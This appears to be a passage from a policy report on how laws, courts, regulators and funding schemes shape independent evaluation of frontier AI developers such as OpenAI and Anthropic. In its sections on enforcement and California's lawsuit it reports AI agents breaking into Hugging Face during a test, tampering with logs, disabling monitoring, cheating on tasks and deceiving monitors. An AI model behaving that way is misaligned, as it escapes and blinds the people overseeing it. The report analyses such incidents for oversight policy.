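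The Act may not cover some escapes. Its systemic-risk duties apply once a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an unreleased research model. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape during testing. If a court accepted this reading, the law would be weakest during internal use, where the outside evaluators now working at OpenAI expect to find the most serious problems.

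### What the code of practice asks of evaluators

The code of practice is more specific than the Act about outside experts. A company that signs it agrees to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each model that poses systemic risks. The two main exceptions are when the new model is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed, and when the company has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. The second exception could become a loophole while so few organisations can do these evaluations.

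The code also protects researchers who study a model after its release. Companies that sign promise to give an adequate number of them free access, and not to retaliate when they publish findings in good faith. A company can normally ask a researcher to delay publication by no more than 30 business days, a much firmer limit than any in Anthropic's or OpenAI's published terms for embedded evaluators. But signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the code opened for signature in 2025. Companies that do not sign must show that they comply with the Act in some other way.

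The AI Office is now deciding which evaluators count as independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a plan to score evaluators on their expertise and their freedom from a developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". A strict score could cause problems for Accenture, which sells Claude to its clients, and might also penalise METR for accepting free use of models. Developers who want European regulators to accept their evaluators' work would then have a reason to offer those evaluators better terms. The office has also sought advice on embedded evaluation, in the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

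### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. The report must describe how much outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, so a developer can comply by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved.

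SB 53 makes some voluntary promises enforceable. If a developer promises in its framework to have outside testing done before a release and then skips it, California's attorney general can seek a penalty. The developer can still weaken its framework, as several developers have done with their pledges to pause, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

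| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Fines since August 2026 | 5 days for cybersecurity breaches, 15 for several kinds of serious harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

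The American penalties are too small to change an expensive decision. One SB 53 penalty is less than 1% of the $133 million loss needed to justify the $40 million fix in the earlier example. The law is more useful for creating records that officials, investors and courts can use later.

An outside investigation can also help determine whether an incident is reportable. Under SB 53, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skill when they attacked Hugging Face, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the incident qualifies. METR's finding that some agents tried to tamper with the logs is the kind of evidence that could settle the question.

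SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger to the authorities. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The protection is for a developer's own employees, so it probably would not cover a METR researcher working in Anthropic's offices. New York's Act adds no comparable protection, though the state's general whistleblower law may apply.

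In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that this one could not. The Midas Project could make its case without private access because SB 53 had turned the published framework into a standard that anyone could check. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, and no penalty under the law has become widely known.

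### How two attorneys general changed OpenAI's plans

The clearest case of outsiders changing a major decision at a frontier developer involved charity law. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in December 2024 it proposed turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, can sue to keep charitable assets serving their original purpose.

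In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, sent the two attorneys general an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*. They argued that OpenAI's plan would remove legal protections for the non-profit's mission. A coalition of Californian charities had been making a related argument for months. On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general.

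OpenAI reversed a plan it had already announced, and it publicly credited outside pressure. The critics weren't the only influence, because Elon Musk was also suing to stop the restructuring. SoftBank could cut its planned investment by about $10 billion or more if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025, so the attorneys general could cost the company billions simply by taking their time.

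They accepted a revised plan in October 2025, with conditions. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the commercial company. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and stop a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own release criteria. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the commercial company's board but can observe its meetings.

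Critics did not get everything they wanted. OpenAI removed the limits on investors' profits, and most of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, citing confidentiality. Less than a year later, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed their own staff's safety concerns months before the first hacking incidents, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The committee could use its power to intervene only if such warnings reached it.

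The two officials had the most leverage while OpenAI still needed them not to object. They can enforce the conditions they obtained, but a new demand would probably require a lawsuit or some other pressure. Anyone advising an attorney general on a similar deal should ask for inspection rights before it closes. OpenAI would have given up little in 2025 by agreeing to let outside evaluators report directly to the Safety and Security Committee.

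### California sues OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards and making deceptive promises about safety. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

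The evidence Boone describes comes from OpenAI itself. According to the suit, OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's models cheat on tasks and try to deceive monitors, which resembles what METR's investigators found in August. This does not show that California relied on METR's work, since OpenAI had made similar admissions.

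Outside findings could still matter at trial. One of Bonta's claims is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that the whole community shares. In an earlier California nuisance case, *People v. ConAgra*, the courts held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. A dated warning from an evaluator would be good evidence of what a developer knew and when. It would be stronger if the evaluator had recommended a specific safeguard that the company rejected.

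OpenAI is using outside work in its defence, with its spokesman citing the "independent reports" it has published since the incident as proof that it takes the problem seriously. An evaluator's report can therefore help both sides, and lawyers may start to influence what a developer lets evaluators write. If the state wins mainly by quoting OpenAI's disclosures, other developers will have a reason to disclose less. Laws that require incident reports reduce this problem, because a company cannot legally avoid the risk by staying silent.

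The lawsuit is unlikely to affect any model now on sale, because such cases can take many years. The lead paint litigation, for example, began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. A judge could order temporary measures much sooner, but would need expert advice to decide which safeguards are adequate. The METR and Apollo staff who know OpenAI's systems best would be obvious witnesses, though their contracts may limit what they can volunteer.

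### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic under its power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the inquiry had begun that summer and that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to both companies. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the FTC was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives.

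The agency could use these powers to obtain much that outside evaluators cannot see. A developer can decline an evaluator's request for old emails about a safety warning, but it has to comply with a valid subpoena or challenge it in court. The agency could also use evaluators' published findings to decide which records to demand. So far the agency has only asked questions, and nobody has shown that an evaluator's finding prompted the inquiry.

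In an ordinary deception case, the US Federal Trade Commission usually has to obtain an order first and can seek large fines only if the company breaks that order, as Facebook did. A first case against an AI developer might therefore lead to a small payment or none, but the order's conditions could last many years. Because PwC's assessments of Facebook were poor, the agency would have good reason to include in the order a right to remove the assessor.

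### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called it "morally binding". The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", which Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls track dangerous capabilities, check models' alignment and block cyberattacks.
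2. A dedicated team manages those controls.
3. An external auditor verifies that the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the team, reads the auditors' reports and checks that the company fixes the problems they find.

The fourth layer would send auditors' reports to directors who can demand action, filling a gap that has weakened many outside findings. But Deutscher notes that the companies had already adopted several of these practices. The accord sets no penalty for ignoring the rest. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

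Whether anyone could enforce the accord depends on what a company says about it. The signatories wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", a statement of belief that is almost impossible to prove false. But a developer might tell customers that an outside auditor had confirmed its controls worked, when the auditor had only read its policies. The Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general could treat that claim as deceptive if it was likely to mislead customers about something that affected their choices.

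Two other laws could apply to the same statement. SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, though it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. If the developer sells shares to the public, as Anthropic has done since November, securities law may let investors sue over false statements that affected the share price. In all these cases the legal risk comes from describing audits falsely, so a company could avoid it by having no audit and saying nothing about one.

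An evaluator could make the accord easier to enforce by publishing exactly what it checked. If the developer then claimed that the evaluator had checked more, an official could compare the two statements without technical knowledge.

### Who should choose and pay the evaluators

Most developers currently choose their own evaluators and pay those that accept money. This is practical because a developer knows which specialists it needs, can start work quickly, and will show more to people it trusts. Anthropic's deal with Accenture also brings far more money than charities have provided. But an evaluator that depends on a client for income has a reason to please it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while earning millions in consulting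 fees from it and auditing its accounts.

After Enron collapsed, American law barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and created a public board to inspect their work. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. This offers some support for letting AI developers pay their evaluators, provided that somebody else inspects the evaluators. But accounting has detailed rules about what correct accounts look like, which make a lenient audit easier to detect than a lenient evaluation of an AI model.

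A licensed market would add government supervision. The state would set safety goals and license independent verification organisations to check whether developers meet them. The essay AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* gives the state of the American proposals:

| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | Require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
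| SB 813 (California) | Shield developers from some lawsuits if they met a private body's standards | Failed in 2026 |
| Connecticut's pilot | Let the state approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help developers in court | Enacted in spring 2026 |
| Virginia's study | Examine the model for possible regulation | Assigned to a state commission |

The FRONTIER Act has supporters in both parties, but it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors could then reintroduce it.

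Supporters argue that private verifiers understand AI better than government agencies do, and can update their tests faster than legislators can change laws. The essay objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers under these proposals. A verifier known for strictness could lose its clients to a more lenient one, as in the models of credit ratings. The government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but noticing the leniency would take the technical expertise that supporters say the government lacks.

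Certificates that protect developers in court make this problem worse. If a certificate is worth $100 million in avoided damages, a developer will pay more for a verifier likely to grant one. Connecticut's version is safer than California's failed bill because its certificate counts in the developer's favour without blocking a lawsuit entirely, so a court could still ask how good the verifier's tests were.

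Koivula and Tlaie propose instead that developers pay into a common fund that selects and pays the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or by their estimate $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund, rotate evaluators among companies and give them a protected way to report interference. The experiment in Gujarat supports the basic idea, since auditors there reported far more honestly when factories neither chose nor paid them.

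The plan has two weaknesses. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, help start the fund, and a company that disliked the fund's evaluators could stop contributing. A law could prevent this by making contributions compulsory. The proposed sums are also small compared with current spending. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to spend at least $400 million a year, eight times the maximum contribution from one company. A developer might then treat the fund's evaluators as a formality and listen more to the larger team it pays directly.

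The AI Frontiers essay favors compulsory liability insurance. A verifier that misses a danger may lose only some reputation, but an insurer that misses one has to pay the claim. Koivula and Tlaie describe an early success for a similar arrangement. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association grew into the TÜV safety inspectorates.

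Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which inspections worked, and each explosion did limited damage. An AI catastrophe might happen only once and cost more than any insurer could pay. Suppose a developer has $1 billion of cover and a 1% annual chance of causing a $50 billion disaster. An evaluation programme that halves that chance saves the insurer an average of $5 million a year, but society $250 million. If the programme costs $20 million, the insurer could not offer a large enough discount to persuade the developer to buy it.

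Requiring developers to carry more insurance would narrow the gap, and so would making them share liability. In the American nuclear industry, every reactor operator must contribute if an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's own insurance. A similar rule for AI would give developers a financial reason to care about one another's evaluations. Insurance seems better suited to ordinary losses such as data theft, where insurers will eventually have claims to learn from. For the rarest and largest risks, a compulsory fund with an independent administrator seems stronger, because its evaluators' pay would not depend on the developer's approval or on anyone's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

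### The "regulatory capture" objection

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law for frontier developers. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture".

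At the New York Fed, "regulatory capture" described supervisors who had become too deferential to banks, whereas Sacks objects that a leading AI company would shape the law to hold back its competitors. His objection is economically plausible. If complying costs every developer $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million but only 0.04% for one earning $50 billion. Established developers also employ many of the people whom legislators would consult, and might persuade legislators to require whatever those developers already do.

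A law can exempt smaller companies, as SB 53 does through its revenue threshold. This protects start-ups, but not a rival that has just crossed the threshold. The waiting period could also hurt Anthropic, because a leading company that has to pause for up to 90 days gives close rivals time to catch up, unless they have to pause at the same stage. A company can also benefit from a rule that protects the public, as the power companies that founded INPO benefited from safer reactors.

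Amodei still has an interest in these proposals, but this suggests judging each one by who would control it. Outside testing would favour Anthropic if the law accepted only evaluators who already work there, and would favour it much less if an independent fund assigned the evaluators. Officials could abuse the government's power to block training by using it against a political opponent, so a developer should be able to appeal quickly to a court with its own technical advisers.

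Sacks's objection applies more strongly to the accord he praised than to Amodei's plan. Under the accord, the largest developers appoint their own auditors, and their representatives meet to write the safety standards.
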